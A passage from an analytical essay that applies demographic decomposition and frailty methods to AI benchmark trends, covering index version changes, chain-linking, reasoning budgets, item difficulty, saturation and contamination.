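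If skill and acceptance rise at steady rates over the same period, the line integral gives 0.132 and 0.108, the same as the Shapley value. The two methods agree for any product whose factors all change this way.

The result depends on when the inputs change. Suppose the maintainers repair all the tests on one day, when skill has reached 0.65. Skill contributes 0.05 × 0.80 before the repair and 0.10 × 0.96 after it, or 0.136 in total, and the repair contributes 0.65 × 0.16 = 0.104. The methods can also differ when the measure is curved, even if the inputs change steadily. In the time-horizon example, the line integral attributes 11.25 hours to the model and 3.75 to the software if their doublings accumulate at steady rates over the same period. Splitting the model's improvement into three factors doesn't change this result.

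Shkolnikov and Andreev (2010), in *Age-decomposition of a difference between two populations for any life-table quantity*, call continuous change a natural assumption for time trends because many variables change gradually. Death rates usually change this way, but a new grader or set of tools takes effect all at once. When the dates of such changes are known, replacing the inputs in historical order is better than assuming a smooth path. If a new model and a new test version appear together, they have no historical order, and averaging over the possible orders is a reasonable convention.

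When factors multiply, a logarithmic scale removes the order problem. The model contributes three doublings and the software contributes one, whichever is counted first. A time-horizon trend is therefore easier to decompose in doublings than in hours.

### Equal gains can move an index by different amounts

Forecasters who look for acceleration compare an index's changes in two periods, but the same change in its components can move the index by different amounts in each period. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) splits the difference between two populations' gains in life expectancy into a mortality effect and a sensitivity effect. The mortality effect is the difference between their changes in death rates at each age, multiplied by the average sensitivity of life expectancy to those rates. The remainder is the sensitivity effect, which arises because the same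 change in death rates adds more years in one population than in the other. If death rates change equally in both, the whole difference is a sensitivity effect.

An ability scale can behave in the same way. If all items are equally difficult, the ability estimate rises with the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success. Going from 50% to 60% correct adds 0.41 to the estimate, while going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. The index would rise about three times as fast in the later period, even though the model gained ten points in each. The larger increase may be appropriate, because removing two thirds of the remaining errors is arguably a greater achievement than removing a fifth. But the acceleration comes from the scale, not from a faster rise in the percentage of items solved.

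### What the methods need in practice

Demographers can calculate a birth rate that combines one country's fertility with another's age structure, because they know the formula that links the inputs to the total. AI evaluators often have no such formula, so they have to run an old model with new tools to find out how well it uses them.

The coding example needs only the four scores in the table, not separate estimates of skill and acceptance. Skill's contribution is the average of 0.600 − 0.480 and 0.720 − 0.576, which is 0.132. The benchmark's maintainers would have published 0.480 and 0.720. If they have stored the solutions, they can get the other two scores by grading the old model's solutions with the repaired tests and the new model's with the original ones. When the change concerns tools, time limits or computing budgets, someone has to run the old model again, as METR has done for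 some of its time-horizon estimates. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so it is best to do this while both models are available.

If the old model and its solutions are gone, only the new model's score on the original tests can still be measured. Skill must therefore be changed first, which makes its contribution 0.120. Anyone who reports such a figure should state the order, because skill's contribution could have been 0.144 if the missing run had been available.

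Averaging over all orders requires a score for every combination of old and new inputs, which means eight scores for three factors and 1,024 for ten. A single sequence of replacements requires only eleven scores for ten factors, including the first and last. *Summary of the stepwise replacement algorithm* explains that a complete life table has about 100 ages, far too many to try every order, so demographers replace the rates from the youngest age to the oldest. Benchmark items have no natural order, so analysts can instead combine them into a few groups, average over a random sample of orders or use a line integral. *DemoDecomp* (Riffe, 2024) is free software for both stepwise replacement and the line integral.

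Some combinations are meaningless. *Decomposing Current Mortality Differences Into Initial Differences and Differences in Trends* rejects a simple replacement method because adding one population's trend to another's starting level can produce negative death rates. Similarly, an old AI model may be unable to operate the new tools. If it scored 0.30 with the old tools and zero with the new ones, a calculation that changes the tools first would attribute −0.30 to the new tools, even if they help every model that can use them. In that case, the only useful intermediate result is the new model's score with the old tools.

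## Changes in which tests an index contains and how they are run

At the end of 2025, the best models scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. By late October 2026, the best score was 58. The models had improved a great deal in those ten months, but Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised every test in the index. A plot of the published scores that ignores these version changes will wrongly show AI getting worse.

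### How far the same model moved

The version history on Artificial Analysis's methodology page lists every test added or dropped. The table combines this history with the scores of models that were scored both before and after a change. Aigazine reported the scores under version 3.0, and The Decoder reported those at the launch of version 4.0. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) preserves a copy of the ranking from 7 June, and the other scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcements.

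| New version (2026) | Main changes in content | Model that fared best | Model that fared worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | Exam questions, contest programming and contest mathematics out; office work, factual knowledge and research physics in | Claude Opus 4.5: 70 → 49 | Gemini 3 Pro: 73 → 48 |
| 4.1, June | Instruction-following out; three agent tests upgraded | Claude Fable 5: 65 → 60 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 54 → 42 |
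| 4.2 and 4.3, September | GPQA Diamond out; long office projects and long documents in; harder terminal tasks | Claude Opus 5: 63 → 51 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 → 47 |
| 5.0, October | Three tests out; scientific research tasks and a stricter coding test in | GPT-6 Astra: 53 → 57 | GLM-5.3: 44 → 32 |

Claude Fable 5 had four different index scores between June and September. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it 64.9 at its launch on 9 June and 60 a week later, under version 4.1. Its score was 62 by 1 September and fell to 50 under version 4.3 later that month. Changes of grader matter much less. The August update by Artificial Analysis moved most models by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points.

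Because the model in each pair stays the same, the whole change in score comes from the tests and how they are run. In Kitagawa's terms this is a mix effect, and its size depends on the model's success rates. That is how version 5.0 could raise one model's score by 4 points and lower another's by 12. The new science test, Terminal-Bench-Science, counts for 15% of the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 63% on it, while most models with downloadable weights, a group that includes GLM-5.3, score under 10%.

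The Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked openly available models, had a similar break in June 2024. Its second version replaced all six tests and rescaled the results so that random guessing counts as zero. On a four-option test, where guessing yields 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The rescaling lowers scores but makes them rise faster, because every three points of raw gain there now count as four.

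### Chain-linking

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they replace the basket of goods in a price index. They solve it by chain-linking, which means pricing both baskets in the same month and rescaling the new index to match the old one. If the old index stands at 120 and the new one at 100, the office multiplies all later values of the new index by 1.2, and the series continues without a jump. For a benchmark index, the analyst uses models that have scores on both versions, calculates how much the change of version moved those scores, and corrects all later scores by that amount, in points or as a ratio.

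The result depends heavily on which models have scores on both versions. Linking the versions through GPT-6 Astra lowers every version 5.0 score by 4 points, while linking them through GLM-5.3 raises every score by 12. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 5.0 with 58, so its score on the version 4.3 scale is either 54 or 70. The best score when version 4.3 launched was 53, so the frontier has advanced by either 1 point or 17.

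A straight line through both models' scores links the two versions better than either constant does. The models were 9 points apart on version 4.3 and 25 apart on version 5.0, so a point on the new scale is worth 0.36 of a point on the old one, which puts Opus 5.5 at 53.4 on the old scale. But two models are too few to show whether a straight line is right. If only one link is available, it should be based on models near the level at which the series will continue, which here means GPT-6 Astra.

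In practice, few models may have scores on both the old and new versions. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model architectures, found 87 of its models on the Artificial Analysis site on 2 November, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score. Globaia, which had used the index for a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using it that month because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

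Repeated linking adds another problem, which price statisticians call chain drift. In an invented example, an index averages tests X and Y. Model A scores 80 on X and 40 on Y, for an index score of 60. The maintainers then drop X, which lowers A's average to 40, so the link adds 20 points to all later scores. A year later, model B scores 80 on Y, which the linked series reports as 100. The maintainers now bring X back, B scores 90 on it, and they link the series again so that B stays at 100. B's average on the original two tests is 85, a gain of 25 over A, but the linked series shows a gain of 40. The extra 15 points remain in all later scores. They arose because the series recorded only Y's progress while X was missing, and Y was improving faster than X.

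The real index has had enough versions for such errors to matter. Suppose an analyst converts Claude Opus 5.5's score of 58 to the version 3.0 scale, allowing two points for the rise in scores between July and September. Linking at each break through the model that fared best in the table gives about 90, while linking through the one that fared worst gives about 119, which is above the scale's maximum of 100. These are rough sums from rounded scores, and nobody would choose the worst link every time, but they show that a chain of constant links can't be trusted over five versions.

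A change to an index can alter its trend even if the ranking of models barely changes. Artificial Analysis has noted after some of its changes that the order of the models stayed largely the same. That is reassuring for a reader who wants to pick a model, but a forecaster also needs the distances between models to stay the same, because the slope of the trend depends on them. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for model quality as measured by benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly affected the ranking of models (the agreement was 0.998), but it moved the price index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

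Exam boards also link versions of a test through shared questions. The blogger datamager built an AI index modeled on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, whose scores stay comparable although the questions change every year. Version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index kept four tests from version 4.3, but they make up only 35% of its weight. Linking through questions also requires results for each question, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that benchmark developers should routinely release them. They note that test makers who reuse questions watch for shifts in each question's statistics, since one that suddenly becomes easier may have leaked. A leaked shared question would make the whole new version look harder than it is.

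Results from two tests can't be put on a common scale if the tests share no questions and were run on different models. Jiang and colleagues compare the difficulty of questions in MMLU and its successor MMLU-Pro, measuring difficulty by the share of models that answer correctly. The MMLU results come from 66 models that predate November 2023, and the MMLU-Pro results from 72 that appeared after June 2024. A harder test lowers that share and stronger models raise it, so we can't determine from these figures how much harder MMLU-Pro is.

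Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which it describes as a scale that stays consistent over time. The index uses an item response model. Epoch AI's index does too, and Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks.

### Test conditions as a second kind of mix

Test conditions include how long the model may reason, how many steps it may take, which tools it has and which agent software provides them. The demographers' method adapts well to these conditions if we treat each combination of task and conditions as a stratum. A change in conditions then becomes a change in weights.

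On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on its lowest effort setting, at $0.98 per task, and 58 on its highest, at $10.04 per task. An index that weighted the two settings equally would put the model at 46.5. Publishing only the highest setting would raise that score by 11.5 points without any change to the model.

How much a larger reasoning budget raises scores also depends on the tests. From version 4.3 of the index to version 5.0, the gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's doubled from 10 to 20. Longer reasoning raises scores more on the new tasks, so the effect of a larger budget overlaps with the effect of changing the mix of tests.

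Maintainers often change tests and conditions together. In June, Artificial Analysis raised the limit on one terminal test from 100 steps to 250 and removed a cap on input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads). The company reports that such limits mostly stop models that are stuck in a loop and have no consistent effect on scores, so this change may have mattered little. In October, it added a code-execution tool to the physics test. For the coding test SciCode, it extended the time limit for running submitted programs from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had counted as failures.

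The move to Terminal-Bench 4.0 in September is harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on version 2.1 and 52.0% on version 4.0. The tasks were harder, but the time limits also changed, and Artificial Analysis switched agent software. (METR also changed its tasks and software together.) To separate these effects, someone would have to run the old tasks with the new software, or the new tasks with the old software.

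Depending on the scoring rule, the number of attempts can affect a score more than any of this. Artificial Analysis generally averages over repeated attempts, so extra attempts make a score more precise without raising it. If a model has a 40% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, its expected score is 40% when attempts are averaged, 92% when one success is enough, and 1% when all five must succeed.

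### Separating model gain from budget gain

When a new model scores higher and also uses more computation, the analyst can look up the new model's score at the old model's computation budget. The model gain is that score minus the old model's score, and the budget gain is the rest of the increase.

On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66, four points above Claude Fable 5, and noted that it had used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Across its effort settings, Fable 5.1's score rose from 58 with 13.1 million tokens to 66 with 143.7 million, or about 2.3 points per doubling of tokens. If the gain per doubling is constant, Fable 5.1 would have scored about 64.2 with as many tokens as Fable 5 used, so about 2.2 points of the gain came from the model and 1.8 from the extra tokens. Because the scores are rounded to whole points, the data support only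 a rough split of about half each.

The split looks different when measured in dollars. At its second-highest setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 for $2.72 per task, less than the $3.14 that Fable 5 cost at its highest, so at least three of the four points remain at equal cost. But Anthropic had just cut the price of re-reading stored input by 75%, and a comparison in dollars counts that price cut as an improvement in the model. Tokens are the better unit for judging the model, while dollars are better for judging what a buyer gets. Token counts are also imperfect, because a token from a larger model takes more computation.

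This calculation changes the model first and the budget second. The opposite order requires the old model's score at the new budget, which does not exist if that model's highest setting is below the new budget.

The models that handle requests diverted by Anthropic's safety filters also changed. For Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in about 8% of the index's tasks. For Fable 5.1, either Opus 4.8 or the newer Opus 5 took over, and together they produced about 4% of the output. A small part of the four points may therefore come from a different model.

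Published trends usually omit the budget. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so growth in the top budget counts as progress. The choice of budget can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points when both run at maximum effort, but Sol scores 55 at $1.27 per task, while Opus 5.5 scores only 35 at $1 per task.

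A gain from a larger budget is real for anyone willing to pay for it, and its price can fall quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Claude Fable 5 in July at $1.04 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. A forecaster who extends the trend should still separate the budget gain from the rest, because it continues only as long as budgets keep growing.

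### Tests that enter because models fail them

Maintainers remove tests that have become too easy and look for ones that are still hard. Artificial Analysis said it dropped the instruction-following test in June and GPQA Diamond in September because they were saturated. Readers may reinforce this pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* raises the suspicion that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract the most attention.

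In version 5.0, the index uses only 40 of the physics test's 70 questions, leaving out the 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. This lowers scores and makes each additional solved question add 1.75 times as many points. For example, a model that solves those 30 and 28 of the others would score 83% on the full test and 70% on the subset. Solving ten more would add 14 points on the full test and 25 on the subset.

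It also favours models that were not among the seven. Suppose a newer model solves 30 of the 40 hard questions but only 26 of the 30 easy ones. It trails the older model by 56 right answers to 58 on the full test but leads by 30 to 28 on the subset. The four easy questions it missed are not in the subset, because the maintainers removed the questions that the older models never missed.

Replacing a whole test has a similar effect on the slope. Fable 5.1 scored about 52% on the new terminal test and about 91% on the old one. If all items within each test are equally hard and a new model's odds of success rise by the same few per cent on both, the score near 52% rises by about three times as many percentage points as the score near 91%. Tests on which models start close to zero are an exception, because their scores rise slowly at first.

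Some of these revisions have only a small effect. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated and public questions from its factual-knowledge test, added new ones and corrected errors, scores on that test's own index fell by 2 points on average and by 0.6 points for the median model.

Choosing tests because models score low on them therefore biases the index's level downwards. The effect on the slope depends on how the analyst handles the breaks between versions. The raw series understates progress whenever a new version lowers the leading models' scores, as the changes of January, June and September did. A chain-linked series tends to rise faster than a fixed set of tests would, because the index drops tests whose scores have stopped rising and adds tests with room for improvement. It is less clear whether this overstates progress in ability. Scores on the old tests stopped rising partly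 because those tests had run out of difficult questions, so a fixed set would understate progress.

The timing of the breaks also depends on the pace of progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) says it held back updates to keep the index stable through a series of major launches, then brought some forward in September because the frontier was moving so fast. Breaks of this kind fall in periods of rapid progress, when forecasters most want to know whether progress has accelerated.

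The remedy is to keep running the old tests on new models. Artificial Analysis still does this for the instruction-following test it dropped from its index in June, so anyone can compute a fixed-weight series that includes it. It no longer reports MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench or AIME 2025, the three tests it removed in January, so no one can use its current results to score a new model on the version 3.0 scale.

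## Easy items, ceilings and the items that remain unsolved

Even when a benchmark's items and test conditions stay fixed, equal improvements in a model can raise its score by unequal amounts. Items the model already solves can't raise the score further, and items far beyond its ability add little until it comes close to solving them. To see where a gain came from, an analyst can group the items by difficulty and calculate Kitagawa's performance effect for each group. On a fixed test, this effect is the group's share of the items times the rise in the model's success rate on that group.

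### Why percentage points mislead

In a hypothetical example, suppose a test has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, and a model's skill grows by one logit a year, which multiplies its odds of success on each item by about 2.7 every year.

| Items | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
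| Hard | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Whole test | 0.476 | 0.601 | 0.711 | 0.815 |

In the first year, the easy and hard items each gain 7 points and the medium items gain 23, or 62% of the total rise. By the third year, the hard items have reached the steep middle of the scale and account for 74% of that year's rise. The model improved by the same amount on every item in every year, but a breakdown in percentage points would suggest that it first learned to handle medium items and then made a breakthrough on hard ones. The yearly gain in the total score also shrinks, from 12.5 points in the first year to 5.4 in the fifth.

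Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that as models improve, the items that still distinguish the best models are increasingly the hardest in the test, which also cost the most to write.

Reporting each group's gain in logits as well as in points avoids the false breakthrough, since every gain in the example would then be 1 logit. But a success rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no logit, and a group's average can hide large differences between items. If a model has a 50% chance of solving every item in a group, a gain of one logit on each item raises the average by 23 points. If it has a 95% chance on half of the items and a 5% chance on the others, the average is also 50%, but the same gain raises it by only 5 points.

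Real tests can look more like the second case. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research-level maths questions with known answers, collected from 49 mathematicians. GPT-5.5 attempted each question 20 times. It solved 27 of them every time and 25 never, so its success rate was either 0% or 100% on more than half the questions. An analyst who knows only that GPT-5.5 averaged 52% would expect a better model to gain far more than it probably would.

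### What a small gain can hide

The example assumed that a model improves equally on all items. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) checked how individual items changed when two developers updated small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each version answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. An item counted as changed if its success rate shifted by more than 1.96 standard errors, or roughly two answers in ten.

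| Update | Score | Items improved | No reliable change | Items worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 37.0 → 38.6 | 11.0% | 78.7% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 44.9 → 47.7 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% |

Most items did not change, largely because both versions always solved them or always failed them. Among the rest, losses offset most of the improvements. Based on Cacioli's average changes, rising items added about 12.3 points to Qwen's score and falling items removed about 9.5, for a net gain of 2.8 points. For Llama, the figures are about 8.2 and 6.6. Some of this movement is sampling noise, but noise can't explain the median shift among Qwen's changed items, which was nine answers in ten.

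The counts for Llama are uncertain because the shares in the table imply 426 changed items, while Cacioli's separate analysis of the items that could change implies 591, which would lower the unchanged share to about 70%. Most items did not change under either count, so a gain of 1.6 points does not mean that the model became slightly better at everything.

The two updates also affected different subjects. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, and the changes in individual items were almost unrelated between the two families (a correlation of 0.11). Evaluations that give each model a single attempt miss many of these changes. For Llama, comparing single answers missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. It is not yet known whether much larger models change in the same way.

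### Sorting items by the older model's results

Defining "hard" items as those the old model failed creates spurious gains on hard items when a new model is tested. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items and solves 50. An analyst labels those 50 easy and the rest hard, then runs the same model again. It solves about half of each group, so its score appears to rise by about 50 percentage points on the hard items and fall by about 50 on the easy ones. This is regression to the mean, in which a group selected for extreme results usually has less extreme results the next time.

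In Cacioli's data, among the Llama items that the old version solved at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none worsened. Among those it solved at least 80% of the time, 105 worsened and none improved. Chance explains only part of this, because ten answers per item leave fairly little noise. An item near zero also has almost no room to get worse, and the analysis excluded items that both versions always failed, so any remaining item that started at zero must have risen.

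Cacioli argues that regression to the mean cannot be the full explanation, since it would not make one family decline in physics and the other in law. That is a fair argument for real differences between subjects, but it doesn't make the comparison by difficulty valid. Two equally able models with different strengths would produce the same pattern, because each would do better on the items where the other is weak. A simple check is to sort the items by the new model's results instead. If the new model then appears to do worse than the old one on the "hard" items, the sorting creates at least part of the effect.

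The remedy is to use difficulty ratings that do not depend on either model. These could come from a separate group of models whose results play no part in the comparison. Question writers' ratings are also independent, but NIST found that they poorly predict what is hard for models. If the only data are repeated attempts by the old model, researchers can use half of the attempts to sort the items by difficulty and the other half to measure the model's success rate. This removes the error due to chance, but not the error due to the old model's particular weaknesses.

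The same problem arises when maintainers build a whole benchmark from items that current models fail. In Leipzig, a contributor could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly, and many contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' replies. GPT-5.5 solved 44 of the 100 questions in its single run during submission. When the company Surge AI later ran the model 20 times per question, the model solved 52 on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 15 to 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13 to 15.

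The models were the same, so the rise is not progress. Judging by how much GPT-5.5's results varied over the 20 runs, chance would typically move a single-run score by about three questions, so a difference of eight is hard to attribute to luck alone. Question selection is a likely cause, although different settings in the later runs may also have contributed. A developer whose next model scored 52 on this benchmark could easily have reported an eight-point gain.

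### Benchmarks that have run out of room

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how many benchmarks have stopped separating the best models. They examined 60 text-based benchmarks and calculated a saturation index for each:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. The index is 1 if all five models have the same score and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A value of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation, and 14 of these had an index of at least 0.9.

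The figure of nearly half depends on the unusual way Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of items, so the 500 maths problems in MATH-500 count as about 22. The five best models on MATH-500 scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With the ordinary standard error for 500 items, the index would be about 0.14, in the study's "low" category, even though the gap between those scores would still not be statistically significant. Across all the benchmarks, switching to the ordinary standard error hardly changes their ranking (a correlation of 0.92) but leaves only 18% of them in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for estimating how many are saturated.

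Scores can also keep rising on a benchmark with a high index. On LiveBench, a regularly updated test, the index was 0.99 and the best models were within 1.1 points of each other, but they scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because better models may still score higher. LiveBench has about 20 points left to gain, while MATH-500 has less than one. When extrapolating a trend, the distance to the ceiling matters as much as the gap between models.

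The study also looked for properties that keep a benchmark useful for longer:

- Age: 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the analysis included other properties.
- Test size: larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. For scores near 80%, the same three-point gap gives an index of 0.97 with 100 items and 0.75 with 10,000.
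- Expert curation: benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age. The crowdsourced ones were older on average, which makes the size of the advantage uncertain.
- Hidden test data: Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 were private, however, which is too few to rule out a substantial benefit.

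### Unsolved items as a population

In the logit example, the score slowed down because the easy items ran out. Demographers have a more general way to describe this. We can treat a benchmark's unsolved items as a population that items leave when they are solved, just as people leave the population in a life table when they die. The easiest items leave first, so the remaining population becomes harder on average even though no single item gets harder.

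*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) illustrates this with oil exploration. Over the previous century, finding a given amount of oil had required ever more drilling. This could happen even if geologists became steadily more expert. People tend to find the largest and most accessible fields first, so the remaining fields could become harder to find faster than geologists' skills improved.

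In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed methods for populations whose members differ in this way. In their model, each person has a fixed frailty z, which multiplies a baseline death rate μ. For benchmark items, z can stand for how solvable an item is, so an item with z = 2 has twice the average chance of being solved in the next week. Nobody observes z directly, so the model assumes that it follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, with mean 1 and variance γ.

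Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, set out the resulting formulas. If H is the baseline rate added up over time, then

unsolved share = (1 + γH)^(−1/γ)

observed solving rate = μ / (1 + γH)

The observed rate is the speed at which items are being solved, divided by the number still unsolved. Let γ = 1 and let the average item have a constant solving rate of 1 a year, so that H equals the time t. With a variance of 1, the density of z is e^(−z), and an item with solvability z is still unsolved after t years with probability e^(−zt). Multiplying the two and integrating over z gives an unsolved share of 1/(1 + t). The observed rate is also 1/(1 + t).

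| Years | Unsolved, items differ | Observed rate, items differ | Unsolved, items identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 37% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.33 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 5% |

The score rises by 50 points in the first year, 17 in the second and 8 in the third. The observed solving rate falls from 1 to 0.25, even though each unsolved item is as likely to be solved in the next week as it was at the start. A flattening curve therefore need not mean slower progress. Here the rate falls because the items left after three years are, on average, a quarter as solvable as the original set.

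To keep the observed rate at 1 in this example, every item's solving rate would have to grow about 2.7-fold each year, or 20-fold in three years. A steady observed rate would therefore indicate rapid acceleration. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard concluded that standard methods, which ignore differences in frailty, underestimate past progress against mortality. The bias has the same direction for benchmarks, because faster solving leaves harder items, which holds down the observed rate.

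This effect also distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose one developer's models solve every item at twice the rate of a rival's. After three years, the faster developer has 14% of the items left and the slower one has 25%, but their observed solving rates differ by only 14% because the faster developer's remaining items are harder. Someone who compared only recent progress would conclude that the rival had almost caught up.

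### Telling selection from a real slowdown

A curve can flatten while progress is steady, as in the model, or because progress is slowing. If all items were identical and the solving rate fell as 1/(1 + t), the table's second and third columns would be unchanged. Telling the two explanations apart requires more evidence, and the most useful is repeated attempts on the same items.

A fixed model's ability doesn't change between repeated attempts, so a slowdown in newly solved questions must come from the questions. In Leipzig, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 52 questions on the first attempt and 75 at least once in 20 attempts. If it had a 52% chance on every question, it would have solved about 77 within two attempts. The corresponding counts for Claude Opus 4.7 were 15 on the first attempt and 44 in 20.

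Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the mathematics of this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used results from Pythia, a family of older language models, on 128 maths problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems improves much more slowly, following a power law, because a small fraction of problems have extremely low success rates and, as attempts increase, account for most of the remaining failures.

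Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that if the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) over k attempts, the density of single-attempt success rates p must behave like p^(b−1) near zero, where the hardest items lie. The gamma model fits this rule with b = 1/γ. With γ = 1, the density is flat near zero, and the unsolved share falls as 1/t in the long run. With γ = 2, there are more very hard items and the unsolved share falls only as 1/√t, so t must increase about fourfold to halve it.

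*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the frailty argument to the curve relating an agent's success to task length. Success declines more slowly with length than a constant risk of failure would imply. Zhao proves that curves of the usual shape, unless they are too steep, could come from tasks that each have a constant risk, if that risk differs between tasks. They could equally come from agents becoming less likely to fail as they get further into a task, which is what some analysts had inferred. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations.

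Running each task twice can help test whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If each task has its own constant risk, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so the share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds. A difference between these shares suggests that the risk rises or falls during a task, provided that runs are independent and that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty.

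The same idea can be adapted to unsolved items. Suppose two developers work independently and each has left 25% of a benchmark unsolved after three years. If the items are identical and progress has slowed, both developers will have failed on about 6% of the items (a quarter of a quarter). If the items differ as in the gamma example, both will have failed on 1/(1 + 2t) of them, or 14% at t = 3. However, real developers use similar data and methods, so they would both fail on more than 6% of the items even if all items were equally solvable.

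Zhao's method also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be in a short one. Four experiments on two open reasoning models contradicted this. Doubling the number of steps lowered the models' accuracy on the shared first steps in all four, largely because the prompts contained longer lists. A hidden difference between items is therefore only one of several possible explanations for a bend in the curve.

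### Where the comparison with mortality fails

A solved item can become unsolved again. In September 2026, Stump and colleagues gave the Leipzig questions to seven newer models in nine configurations, with one attempt per question. All nine configurations failed the same four questions, although earlier models had solved three of those questions. Weaker models had solved two of the three when given 20 attempts per question. Cacioli's worsened items are a milder case, since their success rates dropped but didn't necessarily reach zero.

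If an item counts as solved once any model has solved it, it stays solved by definition, but the count of solved items then grows with the number of attempts. The number of Leipzig questions that no model had ever solved fell from 41 to 16, then to 2 and finally to 1. The first drop involved no new models, only 20 attempts each by three models that had already taken part. Later stages added stronger models, web search and code execution. Stump and colleagues warn against comparing the stages directly, and a solving rate fitted to these four numbers would mostly measure changes in the procedure. The best single-run score, which rose from 44 to 91, gives a fairer comparison, but the newer models had tools that the older ones lacked.

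Benchmark items are also less independent than human deaths, because many are often solved at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 of the Leipzig questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one (at a somewhat higher effort setting), so one new tool can make many items solvable at once. Shared subject matter has a similar effect, and Stump and colleagues expect future models to do better partly because the research papers behind many questions are entering the training data. A statistical model that treats items as independent will understate the uncertainty of its forecasts and underestimate the chance that a single release ends a long plateau.

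An item's solvability can change, although the gamma model assumes it is fixed. A hard question can become easy when a key result is published, and some items may never be solvable, for instance because the answer key is wrong. Vaupel and Yashin discuss populations in which one group is immune to the event that removes the others. If a tenth of a benchmark's items can never be solved, the unsolved share levels off at 10% however good the models become, and the observed solving rate falls to zero.

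Another difference is that life tables usually start at birth, whereas maintainers often build a benchmark from items that several generations of models have already failed to solve. In the gamma example, if a benchmark contained only the items left after three years, its observed rate would start at 0.25 and fall to about 0.14 over the next three years. This is a 43% drop, compared with 75% for the original benchmark over its first three years. Scores on two benchmarks can therefore flatten at different speeds even when models improve at the same pace on both.

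## Estimating how much contamination adds to a gain

Kitagawa's formula counts points gained from leaked items as performance. To separate out those points, researchers have to estimate what the model would have scored without the leak.

### Exposure times inflation

For a single model, we can write

observed score = clean skill + exposure × inflation

Clean skill is the score the model would get if its training data contained nothing derived from the test. Exposure is the share of test items that leaked into the training data, and inflation is the average increase in success on those items due to the leak. If exposure is one fifth and inflation is 30 points, the score is 6 points too high.

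Inflation has a limit, because a leak can't help with items the model would solve anyway. If a fifth of the test leaks and a model would solve 30% of the leaked items without help, the leak can add at most 14 points to its score. For a later model that would solve 60% of them, the maximum is 8 points. As models improve, the same leak can add less to their scores, which makes progress look slower than it is.

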